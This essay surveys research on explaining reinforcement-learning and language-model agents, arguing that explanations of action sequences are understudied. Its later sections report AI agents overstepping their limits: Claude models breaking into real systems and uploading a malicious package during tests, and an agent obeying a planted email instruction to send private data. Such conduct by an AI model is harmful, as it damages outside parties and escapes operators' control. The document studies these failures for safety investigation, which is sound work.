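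A decision tree of the whole policy would have no tests and a single leaf, "always move". An engineer who knew that batteries are sometimes low could spot the flaw before the robot ever failed. But the tree also describes every successful delivery, so it does not show why this run failed. A HIGHLIGHTS summary would draw attention to cell two, where the Q-value gap is largest.

The replay shows that the robot set out with two units of charge on a journey that needed three, and that charging first would have saved the delivery. It does not show whether this was a rare slip or whether the robot would do the same again. The tree shows that it would, because none of the tree's branches test the battery level. The engineer can therefore expect the robot to fail whenever it starts with fewer than three units, and can retrain it with different battery levels.

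## How large is the imbalance, and how much of it depends on the counting?

Explaining the delivery robot's failure took a replay of one run, and researchers have worked least on explaining such sequences of actions. Saulières counts 13 works on sequences, 90 on actions and 176 on policies. Attention mechanisms, one of three ways of making saliency maps, are the subject of 15 works, more than sequences as a whole.

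This count depends on many small decisions, such as whether to include papers that weren't meant to explain anything. With other reasonable decisions, the share for sequences ranges from under 4% to about 16%.

### Adding up the tables

| Target | Groups | Sum | Stated total | Share of all placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 88 interpretable policies, 29 policy summaries, 49 human-readable decision processes, 10 visual analyses | 176 | 176 | 63% |
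| Action | 54 on feature importance, 31 on expected outcomes, 4 that use both | 89 | 90 | 32% |
| Sequence | 6 counterfactual sequences, 4 on important elements, 3 human-readable decision processes | 13 | 13 | 5% |

The groups under actions add up to one fewer than the stated total, and some of the subtotals are also slightly off. Saulières gives 34 surrogate models but lists 35, gives 15 uses of SHAP and LIME but lists 16, and gives 31 works on expected outcomes but lists 32. Counting the entries gives 177 works on policies, 91 on actions and 13 on sequences. The errors change the share of sequences by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

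The percentages are shares of 279 placements rather than of papers, because 18 works appear in more than one place, which adds 20 placements. IxDRL, for example, is a framework that groups an agent's runs by their notable features and also computes SHAP values. It appears three times, as a policy summary made of sequences, for SHAP values over many states and for SHAP values in a single state. None of the 13 works on sequences appears more than once, so counting each work once raises their share slightly, to 5%.

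Saulières also gives a smaller figure, 238, for the papers that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning. Removing the repeats from the 281 individual entries leaves 261 works, which is 23 too many. The extra works are probably ones with another main goal. The survey marks about 30 of these, all of them under policies:

- eight hierarchical agents
- four methods that learn policies or Q-values in the form of trees
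- 11 readable rewards or models of the environment
- seven methods from relational reinforcement learning, which describes a state as a set of objects and the relations between them.

The first three groups total exactly 23, so Saulières may have left them out of the 238 and kept the relational methods, but this is a guess based on the arithmetic.

### What changed between the two versions

Saulières's July 2025 preprint of the survey has totals of 175, 89 and 11, the last of which is for sequences. The journal version of October 2026 has 176, 90 and 13. The share of sequences rose from 4.0% to 4.7%, which could look like the start of a trend.

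The change is almost certainly a correction. The July text already describes HXP and Backward-HXP, two methods by Saulières and colleagues for finding the important actions in a run, but its table of works on sequences omits them. Adding them raises the count from 11 to 13. The July table for actions omits a third method from the same group, SXp, which explains an action by showing the best, the worst and the most probable sequence that could follow it. Adding it raises the count for actions from 89 to 90. The policy groups in the July tables already added up to 176.

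The corrected count also depends on only a few people. Saulières is an author of two of the 13 works, and Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez are authors of another two. If these two groups had worked on something else, the total would be nine.

### Recounting under other rules

To measure how much effort has gone into explanation, one could reasonably exclude the 30 works that had another main goal. Doing so reduces the number of policy works to 146 and their ratio to sequence works from 13.5 to about 11.

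Reviewers who reserve the word "explanation" for something produced after training would go further and leave out everything that Saulières labels "inherently understandable". This would remove 54 policies that are readable from the start, 33 tasks with readable states, rewards or dynamics, and one of the works on sequences, the system that reconstructs medical images with standard filters.

The count depends most on how we classify works that use sequences to explain something else. Saulières places 13 of them under policies, as summaries, and five under actions, as expected outcomes. Moving all 18 to the sequence category raises it to 31 placements, or 30 different works, because the paper by Amitai, Septon and Amir appears under both policies and actions.

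That move is generous, because most of the summaries do not explain a particular run, and some of the 18 hardly show sequences. Gottesman and colleagues, for instance, look for the single transitions in a set of training data that most affect what an agent learns from it. Luss and colleagues group the states an agent could reach from its current one and pick out a few of them as likely subgoals. So 31 is best read as an upper limit for Saulières's selection of papers.

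The count of 13 also drops to ten if we exclude the image filters, whose placement is debatable, and the two studies by Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, which did not analyse trained agents.

| Rule | Policies | Actions | Sequences | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saulières's totals | 176 | 90 | 13 | 4.7% |
| Leave out three doubtful works on sequences | 176 | 90 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Leave out works with another main goal | 146 | 90 | 13 | 5.2% |
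| Leave out "inherently understandable" works | 89 | 90 | 12 | 6.3% |
| Move works that use sequences to the sequence category | 163 | 85 | 31 | 11.1% |
| Make the last two changes together | 76 | 85 | 30 | 15.7% |

Sequences have the fewest works in every row. Even in the bottom row, which combines the two counting rules that favour them most, each of the other targets has more than twice as many.

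The size of the gap is much less stable. Policies outnumber sequences by 13.5 to 1 in the first row and by 2.5 to 1 in the last. The lead of policies over actions is not secure either, because it disappears when the inherently understandable works go. (That comparison is a little unfair to policies. Many of the works on attention build a module into the agent before training, but Saulières does not apply the label to actions, so they all stay in.)

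### Do other reviews find the same gap?

Milani and colleagues have no category for sequences, but their table of representative works allows a rough check. Saulières's tables include 45 of its 46 entries. If each of those 45 works is counted once and sorted by Saulières's targets, about 26 explain policies, 18 explain actions and one, EDGE, explains sequences.

This agrees well with the larger count but supports it only weakly. Milani and colleagues chose a sample to illustrate their categories and did not try to list everything. Eight of the 13 works on sequences date from 2022 or later, so most of them came too late for a survey published that year. The check is also not independent, because their survey is one of the 12 from which Saulières collected papers.

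Bekkemoen's review would be a better test because it covers 189 studies and Saulières did not use it as a starting point. But it sorts studies by how they explain an agent, so someone would have to reclassify each one by what it explains. The scheme of Qing and colleagues has the same problem.

So no other review confirms the 5% figure. The lack of a category for sequences in those reviews is only weak evidence that few papers on them exist. A reviewer without such a category will put a paper about sequences under another heading, as Milani and colleagues did with EDGE, which makes these papers hard to notice as a group.

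### Works the survey missed

Clifford and colleagues, whose method ranks whole runs, name four earlier works that specifically aimed to explain trajectories. Comparing their list with the survey gives an idea of how complete the survey is:

| Work | What it does | Place in Saulières's survey |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS (2018) | Shows clips around important states | Policy summary |
| Frost and colleagues (2022) | Take the agent to states it did not see in training and show how it continues from there | Policy summary |
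| Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) | Trace decisions to groups of training sequences | Not listed |
| Takagi and colleagues (2024) | Group the agent's internal representations of states to display the main transitions in a run | Not listed |

None of the four is among Saulières's 13 works on sequences, and Clifford and colleagues cite none of the 13. Both sets of researchers wanted to know how people explain an agent's runs, so the complete lack of overlap may be more informative about the field than either omission alone.

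Part of the reason is the difference between what a paper explains and what it uses to explain it. Deshmukh and colleagues' paper would belong under actions even if the survey had included it. Takagi and colleagues' paper could belong under sequences or policies, depending on what the user wants to know.

Two clearer omissions are StateMask (2023) and RICE (2024), both of which appeared before the survey's cutoff. Including them would increase the group on important elements from four works to six. Adding the Takagi paper as well would bring the total for sequences to 16, or 5.7% of placements.

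If Saulières's survey missed no works on policies or actions, it would have to have missed 17 on sequences for their true share to be 10%, and 77 for them to be as numerous as works on actions. Missing 17 is plausible, because the survey includes only two of the four papers that Clifford and colleagues name, though four papers are too few to estimate how much is missing overall. Missing 77 would mean that Saulières found only about one in seven of the works on sequences.

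The survey also undercounts the larger categories, because Saulières gives only a selection of the work on saliency maps, hierarchical agents and relational reinforcement learning. Complete lists would raise the totals for actions and policies, possibly by more than the total for sequences.

### Explanations of plans

The totals also leave out research from the neighboring field of automated planning. There, a program receives a description of the available actions, with their preconditions and effects, and works out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Researchers in explainable planning have been trying to explain such sequences for years. Saulières recommends their work to researchers in reinforcement learning but does not count it.

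The survey describes about a dozen methods from this area. Seegebarth and colleagues translate a plan into formal logic, so that a user can ask why a step is there or why it has to come before another and get a proof as the answer. Kim and colleagues compare a set of good plans with a set of bad ones, looking for a statement about the order of events that is true only of the good plans. Another method looks for "bugs", which are states where continuing the current plan is worse than following the best one.

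Adding a dozen such works on planning would raise the count for sequences from 13 to 25 of 291 placements, or about 9%. There is a good reason to leave them out, since a planner starts from a model that people can usually read, while the agents in the survey learned by trial and error and often have no such model. But the shortage is specific to agents that learn, because research on planning has also studied how to explain a series of actions.

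### Is the gap closing?

The dates of the 13 works do not show much growth. One is from 2018, one from 2020, three from 2021, two from 2022, three from 2023 and three from 2024. Including StateMask and RICE would raise the counts for 2023 and 2024 to four each. Output has been two to four papers a year since 2021, and with numbers this small, one research group's publication schedule could account for the changes.

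These dates also can't show whether the share of papers on sequences was rising or falling, because the survey does not give yearly totals for policies and actions. If work on policies and actions was growing quickly over the same years, a steady three papers a year on sequences would mean a widening gap.

There is even less evidence for the period after 2024. Researchers have continued to study sequences, as in MAGIC-MASK and the ranking of runs that Clifford and colleagues published in December 2025. Clifford and colleagues write that much of the field still concentrates on single decisions, which suggests that people working on the problem think it persists. But authors usually open a paper by describing a gap that the paper will fill, and Clifford and colleagues give no count. They also class their own method as a policy-level explanation, so a future survey that relied on authors' labels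 would not record it as work on sequences.

Sequences were likely the least studied of the three targets up to 2024. We don't know whether they are catching up, because a handful of recent papers is too few to show a trend in either direction.

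## Why have sequences been studied less?

Saulières suggests that sequences have been studied less partly because research on explaining classifiers has influenced the field, and nearly all of that research explains either one decision or the whole model. Saulières does not test this assumption. Other possible causes are the theory of Markov decision processes, the effort needed to compare sequences, the difficulty of checking explanations of them, and the separation between reinforcement learning and automated planning.

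### Inheritance from classifiers

Milani and colleagues write that a large portion of the techniques for explaining reinforcement learning come from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that includes classification. A classifier doesn't produce sequences of actions, so people ask either about one label or about the classifier in general. People who treat an agent's state as the input and its action as the label can reuse methods for explaining classifiers, and they tend to ask the same two questions.

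Baier and colleagues trace this bias to the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in 2017. They write that the programme strongly shaped the field's priorities, and that many early advances concerned systems that make one-off decisions. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, also write that the programme originally focused on tasks such as classification.

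The programme's documents only partly support this history. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set two problem areas from the start: classifying events in multimedia data, and learning policies for a simulated autonomous system. DARPA chose them to represent classification and reinforcement learning. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists 11 development teams. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both, so more than half worked on autonomous systems.

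The programme does seem to have taken its choice of what to explain from classifier research. In the call, DARPA asked for explanations of "individual decisions" and of a system's overall strengths and weaknesses. The measures of success that Gunning and Aha describe include how well users understand individual decisions and the overall model, and how well they predict what the system will do. None of the measures covers whether users understand why a particular mission turned out as it did. Sequences did get some attention, though. In DARPA's example for autonomous systems, the system explains its behaviour in a review after the mission. A team at the Palo Alto Research Center was also building an interface that traced a drone's flight on a map and divided it into segments to explain.

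Saulières's tables allow a rough test of the hypothesis. Saliency maps, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual states all have counterparts in classifier research, so up to 52 of the 90 works on actions could count as inherited. This count is generous, because 15 of the saliency works build an attention module into the agent. Among the works on policies, the 34 surrogate models are the clearest case of inheritance, since Milani and colleagues point out that imitating a policy amounts to classifying states by their actions. Another 26 directly learn rules, decision trees or equations, which are also familiar forms of classifier.

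If inherited methods were the whole cause, removing them should bring the three targets much closer together:

| Works counted | Policies | Actions | Sequences | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 176 | 90 | 13 | 4.7% |
| Without methods that have classifier counterparts | 116 | 38 | 13 | 7.8% |

The share of works on sequences rises but stays below 8%, even though the second row still includes all 13 of them. Many of the remaining works explain rewards, hierarchies of subtasks or expected outcomes, which a photograph classifier doesn't have. Researchers designed these methods for agents, but most of the methods still explain policies and actions.

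They may have inherited the two questions even when their methods were new. This version of the hypothesis fits DARPA's documents well, but counting the methods cannot test it.

### The Markov argument

An agent in a Markov decision process needs only the current state to choose its action, so explaining sequences of actions separately can seem unnecessary. Anyone with a readable policy and a record of the states can work out why the agent took each action.

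Saulières, Milani et al. and Baier et al. do not give this argument as a reason for the shortage, so its influence on researchers is conjecture. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because the delivery robot's policy of always moving accounts for every action in its failed run.

But the policy doesn't explain the failure, because the same policy succeeds when the robot starts with more charge, and the starting charge comes from the environment.

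Earlier choices matter too. When the robot reaches cell two, its state includes an empty battery. The Markov property lets an engineer predict what happens next from that state alone, but to find out why the battery is empty, the engineer has to look at what the robot did at the depot. Baier and colleagues describe sequential decisions as related choices that may depend on earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states. They suggest that explaining such choices may require new concepts, such as trajectories and key events.

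In many agents, the latest observation does not even determine the action. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings often uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory m from one step to the next:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the latest observation, and the agent chooses its action from mₜ. If a car passes a roadworks sign and slows down two minutes later on a clear road, the camera image when it slows would not explain why. Milani and colleagues note that recurrent networks are common in reinforcement learning because their memory encodes the parts of the history critical for decisions.

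One can defend the Markov argument by treating the memory as part of the state, which does make the process Markov again. But the state then contains numbers that summarise the past, and the only way to explain them to the passenger is to mention the sign.

Experiments with language-model agents, which are large language models that act over many steps by calling tools and reading the results, suggest how much history can matter. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) collects several. In one, agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% when each bug came with a correct copy of the software, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. In another, agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. When the experimenters replaced rounds in the record with invented cooperative ones,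 one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models changed less.

The first experiment changed the agent's environment, while the second changed only what the agent could read about the past. Both results are evidence against the idea that a run needs no explanation of its own, but they can't show whether the Markov argument discouraged anyone from studying sequences.

### The cost of comparing sequences

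An agent that chooses among A actions at each of T steps has A^T possible sequences. With four actions and 20 steps, that is 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that completed a million runs a second would need nearly 13 days to try them all, whereas explaining a single action involves only three alternatives.

These figures exaggerate the problem because hardly any method tries every sequence. If at most three of the 20 actions may change, only 32,551 sequences remain, including the original. Changing one action at a time takes 60 replays. Some searches are still hard in the worst case, and the one over continuous states is NP-hard, but EDGE and similar methods do not search through alternatives at all.

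The number of possible sequences is a poor explanation for the imbalance, because there are also very many possible policies, yet policies have received the most attention. A task with four actions and only 20 states has 1.1 trillion possible deterministic policies, and most tasks have far more states.

The need for a simulator is a more serious obstacle, but it explains the lack of applications outside simulators better than the lack of papers. To make a heat map, a researcher needs the agent and some altered copies of one state. To find out how a run would have ended after a different action, the researcher also needs the environment or a model of it. This is a problem in medicine, where nobody can return a patient to an earlier state and try a different treatment. But researchers have tested most methods for explaining agents on games and simulated robots, where the simulator in which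 the agent learned is still available.

Even with a simulator, a replay can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states partway through runs in a test environment for tool-using agents, then restored each one and continued with a fixed policy. No language model was involved, so any difference had to come from the replay. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

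The saved states did not include the program's position in its stream of random numbers, so the restored copies had different tool failures from the original run. Saving that position removed every divergence. The final result of the task was the same in every case, so a researcher who compared only the outcomes would have missed the fault.

### Checking whether an explanation is right

Researchers may also avoid sequences because it is hard to show that an explanation of one is good. Evaluation is weak throughout the field. Of the 238 works that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 (23%) compare their explanations with those of other methods, and only 55 include a user study. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they reviewed (24%).

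User studies are no rarer in work on sequences. The works by van der Waa and colleagues, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, and Gajcin and Dusparic all include one, which makes at least three of the 13, again 23%.

Feature importance has the advantage of a benchmark. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides seven explanation methods, five measures of quality and trained agents for six games. One is a commercial online basketball game in which each state consists of 520 numbers. The methods include SARFA, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, LIME and several versions of SHAP.

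Four of the five measures concern fidelity. Two of these hide features and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. If the explanation is right, hiding the features it ranks as important should often change the action, while hiding the unimportant ones should make little difference. The other two disturb the features instead and record how much the agent's output changes. The fifth measure is stability, or how similar the explanation remains after a slight change to the state.

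All five measures apply to one state at a time. The test data for the lunar lander contain 219,392 state-action pairs, and the benchmark can score an explanation of any pair just by querying the agent again, without data on whether the spacecraft landed. This procedure could not test an explanation of why a landing failed.

However, the benchmark cannot be why feature importance has been studied more. It appeared in 2024, and 49 of the 54 works that Saulières lists in this category are from earlier years. Xiong and colleagues probably built the benchmark partly because these methods were already popular, though it may now attract more work on them.

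A benchmark for sequences would need runs in which the decisive steps are known. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for critical states in more complex environments, and relied on human labels. EDGE and StateMask use the same fidelity score, which measures the effect of random actions and does not compare the highlighted steps with a known answer. None of the comparative evaluations Saulières gives as examples is designed for explanations of sequences.

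The nearest equivalent comes from research on language-model agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of these agents. For each run, annotators recorded which agent was responsible, at which step, and why. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to find as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method finds that step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. If one agent acts at steps 3, 9 and 15 and makes the mistake at step 9, an answer of step 15 counts towards agent accuracy but not step accuracy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even frontier models achieved very low step accuracy on Who&When.

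Such collections are expensive to make. The one in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) has only 184 failed runs. A run can have hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing them by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency.

Human labels may also be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that someone who only reads a finished record cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. Who&When Pro, a newer collection, avoids this by replaying runs up to a chosen step and inserting a single error there, which produced 12,326 labels. Reinforcement learning researchers could similarly force one bad action in successful simulated runs and keep the runs that then fail.

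### Explainable planning

Planning researchers may have concentrated on sequences because a user who questions a plan is asking about a sequence of actions. Researchers in each field may explain whatever their algorithms produce, which is a label for a classifier, a plan for a planner and a policy for reinforcement learning. This would fit the counts at least as well as the idea that explainable reinforcement learning inherited its focus from work on classifiers.

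The delivery robot can illustrate three kinds of explanation from this field. Suppose a planner controls the robot and has access to its charge level, which is two units. The plan is to charge and then move three times.

**Causal links** connect the effect of one action to the precondition of a later one. If a user asks why the robot charges, the system follows the links from charging to the goal. Charging adds two units. Without them, the robot would lack a unit it needs for the third move, which completes the delivery.

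**Contrastive explanations** compare the plan with one that the user has in mind. If the user asks why the robot does not leave immediately, the system can add the constraint "no charging" and look for the best plan that satisfies it. No such plan exists here, because the battery would be empty before the third move.

**Model reconciliation** deals with users who disagree with a plan because their model of the task differs from the system's. If Π is the system's model and Πᴴ is the user's, the system looks for a set of changes E, preferably the smallest, that makes the plan optimal in the user's corrected model, Πᴴ + E. For example, a user who believes that the battery holds four units will think that charging wastes time, and telling them that it holds two is enough to correct this.

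The original version of model reconciliation required the system to know the user's model in advance. Later versions allow for several possible models or estimate the model from the alternative plan the user suggests. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe how a system that isn't required to be truthful could abuse the method by choosing false corrections that the user will find satisfying.

Baier and colleagues see no reason in principle why these methods could not work in reinforcement learning, but report very little work on transferring model reconciliation to it. They say such gaps exist because researchers in each field choose problems that suit the information their systems have and that they find pressing, and because very few people look at sequential decisions as a whole.

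The difference in information is an obstacle because all three explanations require a model that lists what each action needs and what it changes. A trained network contains no readable statement that a move uses one unit of battery, so somebody has to write the model or learn it. Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) and Soni (2024) took this step in two of the 13 works on sequences. Sreedharan is also an author of both overviews of explanation in planning and sequential decisions, which suggests that the group working across the two fields is small.

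A borrowed explanation may also be true of the task but not of the agent. A planner puts charging into its plan because the third move requires it, so the causal links give the planner's actual reason. For the trained robot, causal links would show why it should have charged, but not why it left.

### Documented and conjectured causes

The best-documented facts are that many methods came from classifier research, that DARPA asked for explanations of decisions and of overall behaviour, and that little has crossed over from planning. The claim that any of these led researchers to neglect sequences is still an inference. Inheritance from classifier research is the most plausible of the proposed causes, provided it includes questions as well as methods, but it rests on the judgement of reviewers who know the field. Nobody appears to have asked researchers why they chose their targets.

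The lack of a benchmark is also well documented, but it is more likely to slow future work than to explain why sequences have been studied less so far. The idea that the Markov argument caused the gap is conjecture, and the sheer number of sequences explains little of it. The size of the gap also depends on how reviewers classify papers, which accounts for part of it.

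## What does the shortage leave unexplained when safety is at stake?

Whatever caused the shortage, its cost is clearest after an accident, when investigators want to know how one particular run went wrong. At least four safety questions are about a sequence:

- Which early step caused a late failure?
- How did steps that each looked acceptable add up to harm?
- Why did the agent not recover once things had started to go wrong?
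- Did the agent pursue an unintended goal throughout the run?

Explanations of policies and actions help with all four, but they leave part of each question open.

### What explanations of policies and actions contribute

An investigator has to compare the steps of a run to find an early cause. As with the delivery robot, an explanation of one action helps only after someone has identified the right step. A readable policy does not show which states the agent encountered.

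Harm that builds up gradually may have no decisive step. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a hospital, and a manager has to approve any order above £500. In one month the agent places 40 orders of £450 each and spends £18,000 from a budget of £10,000. Low stock and a price under the limit would correctly explain each order without revealing the overspending. Methods that search for the most important step would not help much either, because cancelling any one order saves only £450. A readable policy would be more useful, because a reader could see that none of its tests checks the total spent. However, the reader would have to think of looking for the total, and a neural network has no list of tests to look through.

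Small risks can accumulate in the same way over a long run. To explain such a run, a method would have to track the growing quantity, such as spending or risk, and show which steps raised it.

A failure to recover is easy to overlook because the record contains only what the agent did. Suppose the passenger's car passed three exits after it joined the queue on the ring road. A reward decomposition at each exit might show that the car predicted the queue would clear, and a readable policy might show that it never leaves a road once it is in a queue. Neither shows which exit was the last that would have saved time, so an engineer would have to replay the journey from each one to find out.

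Goals are hard to infer from one action because different goals often lead to the same action. Suppose a cleaning robot takes a corridor that it would be twice as likely to take if its goal were to stay near its charger than if its goal were to clean the building. That choice doubles the odds in favor of the charger goal, and ten independent choices like it would multiply them by about 1,000, so the whole run is much more informative than any single step. This only works if the investigator compares the right goals and those goals lead to different choices. If two goals would lead to the same choices throughout the run, the investigator has to put the agent in a situation where they conflict, or work out from its policy what it would do there.

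### Testing classifier methods on language-model agents

These questions matter a great deal for language-model agents, whose runs can be long. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, covers runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours by the company's models. One run contains nearly 1,900 actions.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, examined whether methods for explaining classifiers still work for such agents. They began with two classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT jobs and other jobs. They altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the explanations still ranked the words in a similar order. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. A high correlation shows that a ranking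 is stable, but the ranking may still be wrong. The higher figure also comes from the logistic regression, which people could understand from its weights without any explanation method.

For the agents, they used two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and AssistantBench has 33 tasks that involve finding information on the web. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. A third model, GPT-5, then read the record of each run and marked which of six rules the agent had broken, without access to the final result. These are the airline results:

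| Problem that GPT-5 marked | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions did not fit the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Agent did not notice or recover from an error | 68% | 68% |
| Inconsistent state tracking | 53% | 19% |
| Invalid use of a tool | 32% | 45% |
| Poor choice of tool | 26% | 29% |
| Departure from the plan | 21% | 13% |

Inconsistent state tracking means the agent's picture of the situation no longer matches the facts, for example because it relies on an outdated constraint. This problem was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with it succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

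The evidence for this is weaker than the ratio suggests. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the same paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. With groups of this size, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and having six problems to compare makes it more likely that at least one would show such a difference. A difficult task could also cause both the confusion and the failure. On AssistantBench the ratio was 0.9, but only two runs succeeded there, so that figure means little.

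Surprisingly, GPT-5 marked poor recovery equally often in failed and successful runs, so this label does not help explain why some runs failed. It may cover many small errors that the agent could ignore and still succeed. Invalid tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones.

Chaduvula and colleagues then reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each rule. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from these values and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked fit with the user's goal first, state tracking second and valid use of tools third. They conclude that attribution can show which problems matter across many runs but cannot reliably locate the fault in a single run.

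That conclusion is reasonable for the set-up, but the set-up almost guarantees it. The six values contain no information about the order of the steps, so no method could have recovered that order from them. EDGE and StateMask score every step, so they would have been a fairer test of attribution.

The study also does not measure how well GPT-5 located the faults. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a language-model judge is subjective and that their conclusions are mainly correlational. Frontier models also have very low step accuracy on Who&When, the collection of human-labeled failed runs, which is another reason for caution.

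### Which part of the history led to an action?

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply attribution to the history itself. They divide the record of a run into pieces, such as a user's message, a tool's result, a retrieved memory or one of the agent's written thoughts. They then choose an action that the agent took and reveal the record to the model one piece at a time, measuring how probable the action has become:

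gain of piece i = log P(action | pieces 1 to i) − log P(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

If a tool's result raises the probability from 2% to 40%, its gain is log 20, or about 3.0. A second stage looks for the sentences responsible within the pieces that have the highest gains. The score of a sentence s is the sum of two differences:

- log P(action | history) − log P(action | history without s), which is high if the action needed the sentence
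- log P(action | s alone) − log P(action | history), which is high if the sentence was enough by itself.

The full history cancels out when we add these, so the score compares the action's probability given the sentence alone with its probability given everything except the sentence. If those probabilities are 10% and 4%, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.9.

Qian and colleagues built eight test runs using an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B. In one, the user asks for the latest email about a project. The email contains an instruction to send private data to a stranger, and the agent follows it. The method scored the email highest and, within the email, scored the planted instruction highest.

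In another run, the agent was supposed to discourage expensive purchases but recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to an earlier message in which the user said that a costly laptop had paid for itself. Nothing in this run counts as an error, so a method that starts from failures would never have examined it. The tracing method is therefore useful for finding out how an agent drifted from its instructions while its work still looked acceptable.

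Five people marked the sentences they thought had influenced the agent, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among them 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a simpler method that removes one sentence at a time. But the annotators were judging what looked influential, and the sentences all five agreed on are probably the most obvious ones, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method finds less obvious influences.

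The formulas can also give misleading scores. If two pieces only have an effect together, the later one gets the credit because the probability rises when it appears. If the agent thinks "I will now send the address" just before sending it, that thought would get a high gain although it explains very little. A short reply such as "Yes, do that" may be essential to the action but gets a lower score because it means almost nothing alone.

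The method also explains individual actions, so an investigator has to know which action to ask about. It can connect a late action to an early message, but it does not show whether the action changed how the run ended.

### Detecting when a run goes off course

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of failure. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to put a toilet roll next to a toilet. The agent starts sensibly by searching the shelves, then acts as if the roll were in a drawer that does not exist, and fails. Its final score of 0 does not show that the early steps were good.

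Their method has three stages:

1. From each step of a run, let the agent finish the task several times and average the rewards.
2. Compare the average with those of known successful and failing steps. Label the step only if it fits one group and not the other. The settings limit each kind of labelling error to 10%, provided that the new steps resemble the known ones.
3. Train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to predict the label. Each step number and each layer of the network gets its own probe.

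The agent was a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model in two text-based worlds. In ScienceWorld, where it carries out school science experiments, the reported probes were right 83% to 100% of the time on familiar kinds of task. On new kinds of task, they were right 73% to 100% of the time, apart from one result of 50%. In ALFWorld, which has household tasks, they were right 60% to 95% of the time. Kaur and colleagues think accuracy differs because ScienceWorld rewards intermediate goals, while ALFWorld rewards only finishing the task.

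These figures exclude steps that the second stage could not label, which are likely to be the hardest to judge. The ALFWorld accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test cases per step. A probe might partly be detecting task difficulty, since a hard task is more likely to fail from the start.

To test whether the activations affect behaviour, the researchers pushed them in the direction of success at the third step of ScienceWorld runs. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% for a more computationally intensive method that trains the agent on preferred runs. This is weak evidence that the direction controls the agent's success, though they tried only one small push.

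A probe of this kind works best as a warning, because it can show that a run's prospects have worsened but not why. The averages from the first stage are closer to an explanation. If the average falls from 0.8 to 0.2 after one action, that action probably caused the drop. But computing these averages requires finishing the run many times from every step, whereas a trained probe needs only the current activations and could operate while the agent is working.

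### How Anthropic explained its cybersecurity incidents

In 2026 Anthropic had to explain four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

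On 30 July Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The models had written this repeatedly in their reasoning. By September Anthropic had concluded that what the models wrote did not justify such a strong claim about what they believed.

The investigators changed their minds after experiments on the recorded runs. They stopped a run at a chosen point, edited what the model could see, and let it continue many times. They also tested how the model judged the evidence outside the run. These are the main results for Mythos 5:

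| What the investigators varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| They showed each tool result to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier record | The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. |
| They added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload | The model said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead just as often, in roughly 45%. |
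| They added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | The model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. |
| They reminded the model which targets were permitted | The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three more turns came after it. |

The last result bears directly on why the agent did not recover. The model could follow the rule, but a few turns of its own activity weakened the rule's effect. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects it also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence.

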